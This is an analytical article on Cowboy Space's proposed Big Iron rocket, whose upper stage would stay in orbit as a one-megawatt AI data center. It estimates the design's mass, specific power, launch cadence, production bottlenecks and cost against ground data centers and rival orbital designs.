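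| Part | Basis of the estimate | Current hardware | Lighter hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five racks | 1.36 t each; then 54% lighter | 6.8 t | 3.1 t |
| Solar wings for 1 MW | 117 W/kg, like Lucy's | 8.5 t | 8.5 t |
| Radiators for 850 kW | 170 W/kg; then 360 W/kg | 5.0 t | 2.4 t |
| Total | | 20.3 t | 14.0 t |

With current racks and solar wings as light as Lucy's, these three items exceed 15 tonnes before counting the stage, pumps or ammonia. Wings like the space station's would weigh 17 tonnes alone. The lighter column uses Forethought's most optimistic scenario, which assumes hardware 54 percent lighter than on the ground, and the best of its projected radiators. The three items then fit, leaving one tonne for batteries, pumps, gyroscopes, lasers and propellant.

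One tonne is not much for a satellite whose batteries alone could weigh more. Running a megawatt of computers through a 16-minute pass in the Earth's shadow takes 267 kilowatt-hours, and batteries holding that much would weigh about 1.5 tonnes even if the satellite could drain them completely. Slowing the processors during the pass would avoid most of this mass.

So 15 tonnes is demanding even if it excludes the stage. If it includes the stage, only 5 to 10 tonnes would remain for the data center, and the solar wings could use up all of that. Cowboy Space could remove the racks' cabinets and other parts needed only on the ground, and the Space-1 modules it is working on with Nvidia may allow this. The company would still need wings several times larger than any yet flown that produce at least as much power per kilogram as Lucy's much smaller ones.

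### Specific power against Starmind, Starcloud and Suncatcher

Specific power, a satellite's electrical power divided by its mass in orbit, is the fairest way to compare designs of different sizes. It matters because launch cost largely determines whether any of them makes commercial sense. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that building in space becomes cheaper once launch costs fall below a certain point. Doubling specific power halves the mass per watt, so the launch cost per watt stays the same even if the price per kilogram doubles.

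One megawatt from 15 tonnes is 67 watts per kilogram. At May's masses of 20 and 25 tonnes, it is 50 and 40 watts per kilogram, respectively.

SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites are smaller. Jin (2026) reports in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* that each will have solar panels of more than 250 kilowatts and a wingspan of over 75 meters. In June, SpaceX described the first version, called AI1, as 20 meters tall with a 70-meter wingspan, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

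The 250 kilowatts may not all reach the processors. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that SpaceX envisions a million satellites generating 120 gigawatts, an average of 120 kilowatts each. Either the satellites have grown since the summer or the two figures measure different things, perhaps peak panel output and average computing power. Big Iron's megawatt is for the computers, so comparing it with the output of Starmind's panels could overstate Starmind's relative computing power.

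In February 2026, SpaceX gave a target of 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne of satellite, or 100 watts per kilogram, but it has not given the satellite's mass. A 250-kilowatt satellite that met this target would weigh about 2.5 tonnes.

Starcloud relies on passive cooling by large flat radiators that are separate from any rocket. Its 2024 white paper proposed a 5-gigawatt station with solar panels and radiators about 4 kilometers on a side, and put a complete 40-megawatt cluster on a single launch. On a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, that would be 400 watts per kilogram, several times the figure for Lucy's solar wings alone, so it is best read as a long-term hope. The company's nearer-term Starcloud-3, designed to fit the slot through which Starship releases satellites, would reportedly have 200 kilowatts and weigh about 3 tonnes, or 67 watts per kilogram.

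Unlike Big Iron, Google's Project Suncatcher spreads the computing over many small satellites. Its 2025 design study describes a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, flying 100 to 200 meters from their neighbors so that short laser links can carry data between their processors at very high rates. Google has not published a mass for these satellites, but its cost estimates use SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini as a reference. That satellite produces 28 kilowatts and has a mass of 575 kilograms, which gives 49 watts per kilogram. Unlike the other entries in the table below, it already flies in large numbers, though it carries communications equipment rather than AI racks.

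| Design | Power | Mass | Specific power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Iron, if 15 t includes the stage | 1 MW | 15 t | 67 W/kg |
| Big Iron, May's lower mass | 1 MW | 20 t | 50 W/kg |
| Big Iron, May's upper mass | 1 MW | 25 t | 40 W/kg |
| SpaceX's target | 100 kW | 1 t | 100 W/kg |
| Starcloud-3 | 200 kW | 3 t | 67 W/kg |
| Starlink V2 Mini, Google's reference | 28 kW | 0.575 t | 49 W/kg |

Big Iron will likely produce 40 to 50 watts per kilogram, about the same as Starlink and half of SpaceX's target. Small satellites are not at a disadvantage in power per kilogram. According to Data Center Frontier's *Comparing Space-Driven Data Center Strategies*, the Los Angeles startup Orbital Compute plans up to 100,000 of them with a combined 10 gigawatts, or 100 kilowatts each. The panel design in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* is meant to produce more than 100 watts per kilogram by doing without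 a rocket stage.

The table is a little unfair to Big Iron because the other satellites' masses exclude the upper stages that carry them. In the worked example, a separate 15-tonne satellite with a megawatt of power has a specific power of 67 watts per kilogram, or 50 if its 5-tonne upper stage is included. An integrated vehicle that saved 0.9 to 2.8 tonnes would weigh 17.2 to 19.1 tonnes and deliver the same megawatt at 52 to 58 watts per kilogram. That is 5 to 16 percent better than the 50 watts per kilogram of a separate satellite and a discarded upper stage. If the upper stage is reusable, it returns to Earth and leaves only the satellite in orbit, so the 67 figure applies instead.

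## Building the vehicles and launching them often enough

Cowboy Space would need a new upper stage for every launch, because each one stays in orbit as a satellite. To keep 20,000 satellites in service, each working for five years, it would have to build and launch about 11 a day. SpaceX, the busiest launch company, flew a Falcon 9 about once every two days in 2025.

### One production line for rocket and satellite

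SpaceX builds Falcon 9 upper stages in Hawthorne, California, and its Starlink internet satellites in Redmond, Washington. Each flight uses up one upper stage, so the 165 Falcon 9 launches in Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* required a new stage every 2.2 days. Semafor's *SpaceX wants to build more powerful rocket than Falcon 9* puts this year's total at around 145, as SpaceX shifts its attention to Starship. SpaceX builds satellites much faster than upper stages, and launched roughly 3,000 Starlinks in 2025, or close to 60 a week. One Falcon 9 can carry 29 Starlinks, based on a Cape Canaveral flight reported by Spaceflight Now (2026).

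Because the two lines are separate, they don't have to run at the same rate. If the satellite plant stops for a month, SpaceX can store the stages or sell the flights to someone else, and if a fault grounds the rocket, the company can store the satellites. SpaceX has also flown several versions of Starlink on much the same upper stage.

Cowboy Space plans to install the GPUs in the stage on the assembly line, so it can't finish a vehicle until the tanks, engine, wings, radiators and racks are all ready. Suppose the rocket parts and the satellite parts are each ready on time for nine vehicles in ten. If the delays are unrelated, only 81 percent of the vehicles would be finished on time. A mission that launches and deploys a separate satellite also needs both a rocket and a satellite, but a spare from storage can often replace whichever is late.

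The company could still stockpile engines, empty tanks and folded wings. But once workers have joined everything together, finding a bad weld or a faulty processor rack would delay the whole vehicle, including all five racks.

Redesigns would be harder too. Nvidia releases new AI processors about once a year, while rocket builders change their designs cautiously because extra mass in one place alters how the whole vehicle balances and vibrates. Cowboy Space could give every stage a standard bay with fixed limits on mass, power and cooling, so that new processors would fit an old rocket. But the bay would be a lot like the payload adapter that the integrated design is supposed to remove, and it would add back some of the saved mass.

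A single production line has advantages, because one workforce builds one product and nobody has to ship a finished satellite to the launch site and attach it to a rocket. The stages would also share an engine. Matnazarov (2026), in *AQŞ kosmosda ulkan hisoblaş tarmoğini yaratmoqçi*, reports that nine Clydesdales would power the first stage and one the upper stage, the same arrangement as on Falcon 9. The shared engine suggests that the upper stage's main fuel is methane, which would leave the ammonia for cooling and small thrusters. However, a Clydesdale at full thrust would accelerate a nearly empty 20-tonne stage at 6.8 g, so the engine would have to throttle down to protect the racks.

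At 4,000 launches a year, the upper stages would need 4,000 engines. If each first stage flew 30 times, as Falcon 9's most-used boosters have, Cowboy Space would need about 133 new first stages a year, with a total of 1,200 engines. Together, the stages would require 5,200 engines a year, or 14 a day, and more than three quarters of them would fly only once.

Solar cells are another bottleneck. By June the company had bought machinery to make more than 10 megawatts of them, according to Yaffe. If that is a yearly output, and the cells are ordinary silicon that loses about half its rated power in orbit, the machinery could equip about five satellites a year. Four thousand satellites would need around 8 gigawatts of cells. Factories already make far more than that every year, but not as huge, lightweight wings that fold against a rocket.

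Blue Origin is spending $330 million on a 1.37-million-square-foot factory for New Glenn's upper stages, due to be complete by summer 2027, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026). The factory could make up to 150 stages a year, so Cowboy Space would need 27 like it. The plant Cowboy Space has leased in Kent is about a fifth of the size and would make around 32 stages a year at the same output per square foot. The comparison is rough, because New Glenn's stages are wider than Big Iron's but do not contain a data center.

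### A body that can travel by road

Big Iron would be 4.7 meters across, according to Matnazarov. A lane on a US interstate highway is 3.7 meters wide, the same width as a Falcon 9. If transported by road, Big Iron would therefore be a meter wider than its lane and need permits and escort vehicles.

Height may be a bigger problem. Bridges over rural interstates typically leave 4.9 meters of clearance, and a 4.7-meter-wide cylinder on a trailer would stand more than 5 meters tall. Drivers would have to go around many bridges, so Woodburn's description of the rocket as "transportable by road" is probably true only on selected routes. ULA moves its 5.4-meter-wide Vulcan by ship, and SpaceX builds the 9-meter-wide Starship near its launch pads.

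Cowboy Space could then run one main factory, test stages at an existing site such as Stennis in Mississippi, and supply several launch sites. Stainless steel suits this plan because workers can weld it in an ordinary building. The narrow body has less skin for cooling, though. A stage 4.7 meters wide and 30 meters long has 443 square meters of skin, 6 percent less than one 5 meters wide, and even the wider stage's skin could not cool a single rack.

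Road transport makes the most sense in the early years. At full rate, 11 oversized loads would have to leave the factory every day, and many states allow such loads to move only in daylight. By then the company would probably want to build its upper stages close to the pads.

### Eleven launches a day

If a company launches r satellites a year and each works for L years, the number in service levels off at

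N = r · L

Each Big Iron launch adds one satellite, so maintaining 20,000 satellites takes 4,000 launches a year if each lasts five years, or 2,000 if each lasts ten. The next table applies the formula to some familiar launch rates.

| Launches a year | Comparison | In service, 5-year life | In service, 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Blue Origin's requested limit for one pad | 250 | 500 |
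| 165 | Falcon 9 in 2025 | 825 | 1,650 |
| 329 | all rockets worldwide in 2025 | 1,645 | 3,290 |
| 2,000 | – | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 4,000 | – | 20,000 | 40,000 |

*Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists a record 329 orbital launch attempts worldwide in 2025 and a partial count of 226 for 2026. SpaceNews counted 324 for 2025 because it left out Starship's test flights, according to AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026). By either count, Stampede at full size would need about 12 times as many launches a year as the world attempted in 2025. The first 20,000 satellites alone would take 2.7 times as many launches as the 7,390 attempts McDowell has counted since 1957.

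Worldwide launches rose 25 percent in 2025, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceOps*. If that growth continued every year, it would take about 11 years to reach 4,000 launches a year, the number Cowboy Space alone would need.

BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* estimates that rockets carried 2.7 million kilograms of spacecraft in 2025. Four thousand satellites of 15 tonnes each would total 60 million kilograms, 22 times as much.

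Most of this follows from the rocket's size rather than the integrated design. A Falcon 9 carrying 29 Starlinks of 28 kilowatts each puts about 0.8 megawatts of solar power into orbit per upper stage, close to Big Iron's one megawatt. But a company that builds separate satellites can move them to a bigger rocket. If Starship carried 100 tonnes of satellites producing 67 watts per kilogram, each flight would deliver 6.7 megawatts, and replacing 20 gigawatts every five years would take about 600 flights a year instead of 4,000. Cowboy Space could match that only by designing a larger rocket, which would be too big to transport by road.

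Failures would add to the count. Eight of the 329 launch attempts in 2025 did not reach orbit. At the same rate, Cowboy Space would lose nearly 100 rockets a year, each with a data center inside. Groundings could be worse. SpaceX stopped flying for about two weeks after a Falcon 9 upper stage failed in July 2024. At 11 launches a day, a pause that long would mean about 150 missed launches. During a seven-month grounding, about 12 percent of the constellation would reach the end of its life without being replaced.

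The 20,000 satellites in the company's application are an upper limit, and Via Satellite quotes the company as wanting to "flexibly scale its operations" as demand and technology change. A fleet of several hundred satellites would need roughly the launch rate of Falcon 9. That rate would still be extraordinary for a new rocket, but Falcon 9 has shown that it is possible.

### Trailheads

Cowboy Space wants to launch several times a day from sites it calls Trailheads, each with about four pads, according to Nexithon Technologies. How many it would need depends on how quickly a pad can launch again:

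pads = launches per day × days between launches from one pad

| Time between launches from one pad | Pads for 4,000 launches a year | Trailheads |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 | 2 |
| 1 day | 11 | 3 |
| 2 days | 22 | 6 |
| 7.3 days (50 launches a year) | 80 | 20 |

SpaceX's shortest gap between Falcon 9 launches from the same pad is a little over two days. Blue Origin has asked the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses US launches, to raise the limit at one of its Florida pads from 12 flights a year to 50.

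The dawn-dusk orbit makes the schedule tighter, because rockets can leave for it only around six in the morning and six in the evening. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if Cowboy Space accepted orbits up to 7.5 degrees to either side of the ideal, each window would last one hour. A Trailhead would have to launch several rockets from neighboring pads, perhaps 15 minutes apart, and then wait for the next window. Several pads at each site therefore make sense, but an accident on one pad could stop work on the other three.

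The sites would also need a clear path toward one of the poles, preferably over water. In a comment to the FCC, the Secure World Foundation, a group that works on the sustainable use of space, lists airspace closures among the effects regulators should examine (*SWF Filing*, 2026). Two bursts of launches a day from each of several coasts would make such closures routine.

Matnazarov reports that an animation shown in October had the first stage landing on a platform at sea. If each landing ship took four days to sail out, catch a booster, return and unload, 11 landings a day would need 44 ships. SpaceX has three. Flying the booster back to land would eliminate the need for ships, but the rocket would carry less to orbit.

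SpaceX has its own plan for thousands of launches a year. It wants to start building a Starship spaceport in Louisiana in 2027, with ten launch and landing complexes, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Unveils 10-Pad Spaceport In Louisiana For Starship*. According to Space Daily's *Louisiana built stages of the Saturn V rockets* (2026), the full project would cost $100 billion and the first flight would be in 2029, but the planned capacity depends on rocket reuse, licensing and a coastal review. In June, Cowboy Space, which has raised about $365 million, still listed securing its first launch pad as one of its goals.

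### Why the company doesn't just buy launches

Yaffe told Woodburn, "Launch capacity is at a premium right now, if available at all." Later events have supported him. Foust reports that SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9, first for shared flights and soon for all commercial missions. Many in the industry believe Starship will mostly carry SpaceX's own payloads. New Glenn has not flown since an explosion on its pad in May 2026, and its return has been delayed to early 2027.

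The US Space Force stopped putting its missions on ULA's Vulcan after trouble with a solid-fuel booster on 12 February, according to a news digest from The Aerospace Corporation. Vulcan next flew in mid-November, less than a day after SpaceX caught its Starship stage, but the Vulcan mission failed. ULA reported an anomaly ten minutes after liftoff, though Foust notes that telemetry suggests the trouble began earlier, while the first stage was still burning.

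Newer rockets are also late. Rocket Lab's Neutron will probably not fly until 2027 because a first-stage tank failed in testing (Berger 2026, *Rocket Report*). Firefly Aerospace and Northrop Grumman have delayed the launch of their Eclipse rocket from 2026 to 2027 at the earliest (Zimmerman, *Firefly's delays launch of its Eclipse rocket to 2027*).

Launches are scarce in 2026, but Big Iron will not fly before late 2028. Blue Origin aims for several flights a week by the end of the decade, and Neutron, Eclipse and Stoke Space's Nova may all be flying by then. Bhatt counters, according to Universe Magazine, that most rocket companies will put their own payloads first. That may well be true of SpaceX and Blue Origin, which have both proposed data-center constellations, but it is less likely of smaller companies that depend on selling launches.

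The shortage is also a reason to own a rocket, but not to turn its upper stage into the satellite. AST SpaceMobile has the same problem, and on 6 November it announced Blacklift, a rocket for its BlueBird satellites, which remain separate from the upper stage. AST will use Firefly's engines instead of developing its own, in a deal worth $1.3 billion: $800 million for a license to make the engines itself, $250 million for the engines of the first three rockets and $250 million for engineering help. The deal alone costs more than three times what Cowboy Space has raised.

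| | Blacklift | Big Iron |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | Firefly's Miranda and Vira | Clydesdale, developed in-house |
| Stages | three | two |
| Material | carbon composite | stainless steel |
| Capacity | up to 20 tons to low orbit | more than 15,000 kg to sun-synchronous orbit |
| Payload | five separate BlueBirds | the upper stage itself |
| First launch site | existing pad at Wallops Island, Virginia, after upgrades | not secured as of June |
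| Outside customers | no | yes |
| First flight | 2028 | late 2028 |

 

Abel Avellan, AST's chief executive, argues that buying engines lets the company skip most of the usual development time. Foust thinks both companies may be underestimating the work. If Blacklift is late, though, AST can keep launching BlueBirds on other rockets that have room. Yaffe's slides for the FCC list outside launchers as the fallback if Cowboy Space's rocket fails, but Cowboy Space would first have to redesign its satellite as a separate spacecraft, because the satellite is built into Big Iron's upper stage.

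### From a combustion chamber to a rocket

The Clydesdale's combustion chamber, which a team of about 30 built and tested in 90 days, is where methane and oxygen mix and burn before the gas rushes out through the nozzle. A chamber test can run on propellant from high-pressure tanks on the ground, without the engine's own pumps. It shows whether the propellants light reliably, burn smoothly and leave the walls intact. Engineers judge how completely they burn from the characteristic velocity,

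c* = p · A / ṁ

where p is the pressure in the chamber, A is the area of its narrowest point and ṁ is the mass of propellant flowing through each second. A value close to the theoretical one means that little propellant is wasted. Cowboy Space has apparently not published these measurements.

It is worth proving early that an engine burns smoothly. In the 1960s, engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale tests to eliminate violent pressure waves in the F-1, the Saturn V's main engine.

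The engine still needs its pumps. An engine with 300,000 pounds of thrust burns roughly 420 kilograms of propellant a second. Raising that flow to 150 atmospheres, a plausible pressure, would take about 11 megawatts at 70 percent pump efficiency. Each engine's pumps would need about 11 times as much power as the data center they help launch. A chamber test also does not cover starting and stopping the complete engine, restarting it in a vacuum, or running nine engines side by side.

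Cowboy Space plans to fire an engine for the length of a full mission in summer 2027, complete its first rocket by the end of that year and fly in late 2028. To meet those dates, it would have to build tanks and more engines before the long firing has confirmed the design. It is allowing about a year and a half between that firing and its first flight, whereas Blue Origin's BE-4 methane engine first flew, on Vulcan, more than six years after its first firing in October 2017.

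| Rocket | Announced | First flight planned at the time | Actual first flight | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 | September 2005 | 2007 | June 2010 | 4.8 years |
| Vulcan | April 2015 | 2019 | January 2024 | 8.7 years |
| New Glenn | September 2016 | by 2020 | January 2025 | 8.3 years |
| Neutron | March 2021 | 2024 | probably 2027 | about 6 years |
| Big Iron | May 2026 | end of 2028 | – | 2.6 years planned |

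Even the quickest of these took nearly twice as long as Cowboy Space plans to take, and SpaceX had already flown a version of Falcon 9's engine on a smaller rocket. A first flight around 2031 would be a good result by these standards.

The company has experienced people. Warren Lamont, its head of propulsion, led engine and booster development at Blue Origin, and Tyler Grinnell was director of launch operations at SpaceX, according to ISS Tracker. But it had only about 45 employees in June, while SpaceX had roughly a thousand when Falcon 9 first flew.

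After first reaching orbit, Cowboy Space would still need years to increase its launch rate. SpaceX took 15 years to go from two Falcon 9 flights a year in 2010 to 165 in 2025, and made fewer than 600 in all. If Big Iron's launch rate grew at the same pace from 2028, Cowboy Space would have about 480 working satellites in 2043, or 2.4 percent of Stampede, assuming a five-year life and no failures.

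### Selling rides on Big Iron Express

Big Iron Express could bring in money during that climb. Customers can use the megawatt of power for computing or anything else, according to Nexithon Technologies. If their equipment replaces the racks and stays attached, the stage would power and steer it, much as the Agena did with its payloads.

Few existing payloads need so much electricity. The largest communications satellites use 20 to 30 kilowatts. More likely customers are those whose plans have been limited by power, such as builders of large radars or of lasers that send energy to other satellites. Radars and lasers would emit part of their power as a beam, so the stage would have less heat to shed than it does with computers.

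A space tug is another possibility. The thrust of an electric engine is

F = 2 · η · P / v

where η is its efficiency, P its power and v the speed of its exhaust. With a megawatt, an efficiency of 60 percent and an exhaust speed of 20 kilometers per second, the thrust would be 60 newtons. That would change the speed of a 20-tonne vehicle by about 260 meters per second each day, enough to carry it from low orbit to a much higher one within weeks.

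Customers who only want to launch an ordinary satellite would benefit less from the arrangement, because they would be paying for wings and cooling they don't need, on a rocket best suited to a single kind of orbit. Cowboy Space could offer them a plain upper stage that releases its payload, but the factory would then have to build a second product, and every Express flight would use a stage and a launch slot that Stampede also needs.

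## What the design does to cost

Bhatt says Big Iron puts Cowboy Space on a path to cost parity with data centers on the ground, and to AI computing that is cheaper in orbit, according to a post by Nexithon Technologies. The post also attributes a date of around 2031 to the company but gives no source for it. Woodburn's report on the October event, one of the post's three listed sources, mentions neither parity nor 2031.

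It would also leave very little time. Falcon 9 flew seven times in its first four calendar years, and the same pace from 2028 would give Cowboy Space seven satellites by the end of 2031. If developing the rocket and satellite cost $1 billion, that would add about $140 million to the cost of each satellite. Parity in 2031 could only mean that, excluding development, one more satellite would cost no more than the same computing capacity on the ground. The estimates below use that more generous test.

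Big Iron would probably still cost more than data centers on the ground. To match them, the vehicle and its launch would have to cost about $8 million to $12 million without the computers, and $25 million is an optimistic estimate of what they will cost. The integrated design saves money compared with a rocket that discards its upper stage. It could also compete with a reusable upper stage on a rocket of similar size, but Starship should be much cheaper for SpaceX to fly.

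### What a kilowatt costs

The cost of each kilowatt of computing in orbit is

C = (F + U + S + K) / P

where F is the cost of flying the first stage once, U is the upper stage, S is the solar wings and other satellite equipment, K is the computers and P is the power they receive, 1,000 kilowatts for Big Iron.

Cowboy Space has not published these costs, so Falcon 9 is the best guide to the first two. In 2020 Elon Musk put the marginal cost of a Falcon 9 flight with a used booster at about $15 million, including $10 million for the new upper stage. That year a SpaceX executive put the cost of the whole launch at $28 million. Subtracting the $10 million stage from each figure leaves $5 million to $18 million for everything else. The table's upper limit for U is $30 million, the build cost that Forethought's model implies for Starship's much larger upper stage.

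Forethought estimates that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, which comes to $25.6 million for Big Iron, or about $5.1 million per rack. The satellite equipment is the least certain item. Its cost in the table is based on an assumed 10 tonnes at $1,000 to $2,000 per kilogram, a price that only mass production could reach.

| Cost of one vehicle | Low | High | Effect of the integrated design |
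|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage flight (F) | $5M | $18M | none |
| Upper stage (U) | $10M | $30M | raises it |
| Wings and satellite equipment (S) | $10M | $20M | lowers it |
| Computers (K) | $25.6M | $25.6M | none |
| Total | $50.6M | $93.6M | |
| Per kilowatt | $50,600 | $93,600 | |

The computers and the first-stage flight cost the same in either design, and the computers account for a quarter to half of the total cost. The upper stage becomes more expensive because it has to work for five years instead of a few hours, and it needs coolant pipes under its skin and a coating that radiates heat.

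The saving comes from the 0.9 to 2.8 tonnes of duplicate hardware that the design could leave out. Cowboy Space would not have to build those parts, and it could use the freed mass for more wings and computers. The value of both together is

G = s · (c + (F + U) / m)

where s is the mass saved, c is the cost of building each tonne of it and m is the mass of the separate satellite it replaces. Suppose the first-stage flight and the upper stage cost $10 million each, the satellite weighs 15 tonnes and the duplicate parts cost $1 million a tonne. The saving is then $2.1 million to $6.5 million per vehicle, or roughly 3 to 11 percent of a total cost of about $60 million. Every extra million spent on making the stage last cancels a million of it.

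Free sunlight is worth less than the sales pitch suggests. A megawatt running for five years uses 43,800 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $3.5 million on the ground at $80 per megawatt-hour. The wings alone would cost at least $8.5 million if they weigh 8.5 tonnes, as estimated earlier from NASA's Lucy probe.

Speed is a better argument, and Yaffe stressed it to the FCC, but companies on the ground can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. Over five years, Forethought's two off-grid designs cost between $0.8 million less and $4.9 million more per megawatt than a grid connection. xAI used onsite power to open its Memphis data center in 122 days. Unless gas turbines or permits run short, few customers would pay Cowboy Space much more than $5 million per megawatt to avoid the wait.

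### Discard the stage, keep it or fly it again

Keeping the upper stage is a good idea if it would otherwise burn up after one flight. The operator has already paid to build it and bring it to orbit, so using it afterward costs only the extra equipment needed to make it last. The gain is G minus the cost of that equipment.

A reusable upper stage is a tougher competitor because its owner spreads the cost of building it over many flights. Recovery has its own costs, though. The heat shield and landing propellant take up payload, and workers have to inspect and repair the stage between flights. If the stage flies N times, needs R dollars of work per flight and gives up a share h of its payload, the integrated design is cheaper when

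F + U − G < (F + U/N + R) / (1 − h)

The left side is the cost of launching a megawatt on Big Iron, less the hardware it saves. The right side is the cost of launching the same megawatt as a separate satellite on a reusable rocket of the same size. Solving for N gives the break-even condition:

N < U / [(1 − h)(F + U − G) − F − R]

If the bottom of this fraction is zero or negative, the reusable stage never becomes cheaper, however often it flies.

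Forethought estimates that Starship could carry 180 tonnes if SpaceX recovered only the booster and 150 tonnes if it recovered both stages, so recovering the upper stage would reduce the payload by a sixth. Small rockets tend to lose a larger share. Stoke Space advertises a payload of about 3 tonnes for Nova with both stages recovered and 7 tonnes with neither. The table assumes that a first-stage flight costs $10 million and that the reusable stage needs $1 million of work after each flight.

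| Cost of the upper stage | Payload lost to recovery | Reuse wins from flight number, if the integrated design saves 0.9 t | The same, if it saves 2.8 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | one sixth | 3 | 45 |
| $10M | one third | 11 | never |
| $20M | one sixth | 2 | 3 |
| $20M | one third | 3 | 6 |

In the first case, G is $2.1 million, so the left side of the condition is $17.9 million. Five sixths of that is $14.9 million, and subtracting $11 million for the first-stage flight and the repairs leaves $3.9 million. Dividing the stage's $10 million cost by $3.9 million gives 2.6, so a reusable stage is cheaper if it flies at least three times.

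Big Iron can therefore compete on cost with a reusable rocket of similar size only if its upper stage is cheap. If that stage costs $20 million, a rival would need at most six flights from each of its own stages to be cheaper. The integrated design raises the upper stage's cost by adding pipes, coatings and longer-lasting valves.

The cost of repairs matters as much as the number of flights. If repairs cost $3 million per flight, the rival in the first case would need six flights instead of three. The space shuttle Discovery flew 39 times, yet the shuttle program cost more than $1 billion per flight on average, partly because thousands of people had to prepare each orbiter to fly again.

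### Why Starship is a different comparison

Starship's advantage begins with its size. The next table applies Forethought's estimates to a separate 15-tonne satellite with a megawatt of power. The estimates assume that it costs $90 million to build both stages.

| How SpaceX uses Starship | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram | Cost of launching 15 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards both stages | $95M | $475 | $7.1M |
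| Flies each booster 10 times, discards the upper stage | $41M | $228 | $3.4M |
| Flies both stages 10 times | $14M | $93 | $1.4M |
| Flies both stages 25 times | $7.6M | $51 | $0.8M |
| Flies both stages 100 times | $2.9M | $19 | $0.3M |

With a $10 million upper stage, Big Iron's launch would cost $13.5 million to $17.9 million after subtracting the cost of the hardware it saves. On these figures, SpaceX could discard a whole Starship on every flight and still launch a megawatt for about half as much. The table's figures are for low orbit, and Starship would carry less to 850 kilometers. But even with half the payload, it could launch a megawatt for $2.8 million if both stages flew ten times.

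But these are SpaceX's costs, and other companies pay its prices. At about $1,500 per kilogram, Forethought's figure for launches today, a 15-tonne satellite costs $22.5 million to launch, more than it would on Big Iron. Cowboy Space's rocket would be worth having as long as SpaceX charged outside customers more than about $900 to $1,200 per kilogram. SpaceX's own Starmind satellites would fly at cost, so Cowboy Space would have a much better chance against Starcloud than against SpaceX.

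The integrated design might work well on a bigger rocket. If SpaceX left each Starship upper stage in orbit as a data center and reused only the booster, it would spend $41 million per flight instead of $14 million, but it could carry 180 tonnes instead of 150. If duplicate parts cost $1 million a tonne, this approach would break even with full reuse by eliminating about 20 tonnes of them, or 11 percent of the satellites' mass, which is within the 6 to 19 percent savings estimated for Big Iron. For a rocket narrow enough to travel by road, the added launch cost is far greater than what the shared hardware can save.

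### How far reuse has come

SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage for the first time on 14 November, on the rocket's fifteenth flight, but has not yet flown one again. Foust reports that the company failed to catch the booster on the same launch, so no Starship flight has yet recovered both stages. SpaceX had already caught several boosters and flown at least two of them again.

Each Starship upper stage has still flown only once (N = 1 in the break-even condition), while the $93 figure requires 10 flights. The most-flown Falcon 9 booster has flown more than 30 times, which suggests that such numbers are possible, but a booster's return is easier. It separates at about a quarter of orbital speed, while an upper stage returns from full orbital speed with about 16 times as much energy per kilogram to lose. The underside of Starship gets hotter than 1,400 °C, and Musk has called a reusable heat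 shield the "biggest remaining problem."

Blue Origin studied a reusable upper stage for New Glenn from 2021 to 2025 and then shelved it. Stoke is trying another approach with Nova, whose upper stage has a metal heat shield cooled by liquid hydrogen flowing through it. Metal should need less repair than Starship's ceramic tiles, but Nova has not flown.

In Forethought's scenarios, Starship reaches rapid reuse between 2027 and mid-2030. Big Iron is supposed to first fly in late 2028, so Cowboy Space could face a fully reusable competitor before it has launched more than a few satellites.

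### What the independent models imply for Big Iron

Forethought compared three data centers on the ground with three in orbit over five years. It spread the cost of buildings and power plants on the ground over 20 years and assumed everything in orbit would be replaced after five. It also added 38 percent to the cost of launch and satellite equipment, because failed chips in orbit leave some of that equipment unused. The last two rows of the table apply the same 38 percent to the Big Iron estimates above.

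| Cost per megawatt over five years | Total | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6M | $12.0M |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8M | $11.2M |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery storage | $42.5M | $16.9M |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2M | $22.6M |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg, 17% lighter hardware | $35.0M | $9.4M |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg, 54% lighter hardware | $30.3M | $4.7M |
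| Big Iron, low estimate | $60.1M | $34.5M |
| Big Iron, high estimate | $119.4M | $93.8M |

Big Iron would cost 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a data center on the ground. For the two to cost the same, everything in Big Iron except the computers would have to cost no more than $11.2 million to $16.9 million. Subtracting the allowance for failed chips leaves $8.1 million to $12.2 million for the first-stage flight, upper stage, wings and other equipment combined. The upper stage alone might cost that much.

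Mass production could bring the cost down. Aerospace companies often expect the cost of a unit to fall by about 15 percent each time total production doubles. The low estimate of $25 million already relies on Falcon 9's costs after more than 80 flights, so it might be the cost of Big Iron's hundredth vehicle. At that rate, Cowboy Space would reach the parity budget between its 2,000th and 12,000th vehicle. Stampede is planned to have 20,000, so Bhatt's path to parity is possible in theory, but the company seems very unlikely to build enough vehicles by 2031.

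Turyshev judges what a satellite operator can afford against a benchmark of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for infrastructure on the ground. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could match that only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. Falcon 9's public price for launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times as high. For a one-megawatt vehicle, the same benchmark allows $10 million to $40 million, whatever the vehicle weighs. The low estimate for Big Iron, $25 million, falls within that range, although operations, communications and idle time would add to the cost.

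Turyshev expects a one-megawatt satellite to weigh 34 to 59 tonnes, including 29 tonnes of solar panels, batteries and radiators. Cowboy Space's figures are 15 to 25 tonnes. If his masses are right, a 20-tonne Big Iron would supply only 340 to 590 kilowatts. Even on the low estimate, the cost of everything except the computers would rise to between $43 million and $74 million per megawatt, too high to meet his benchmark.

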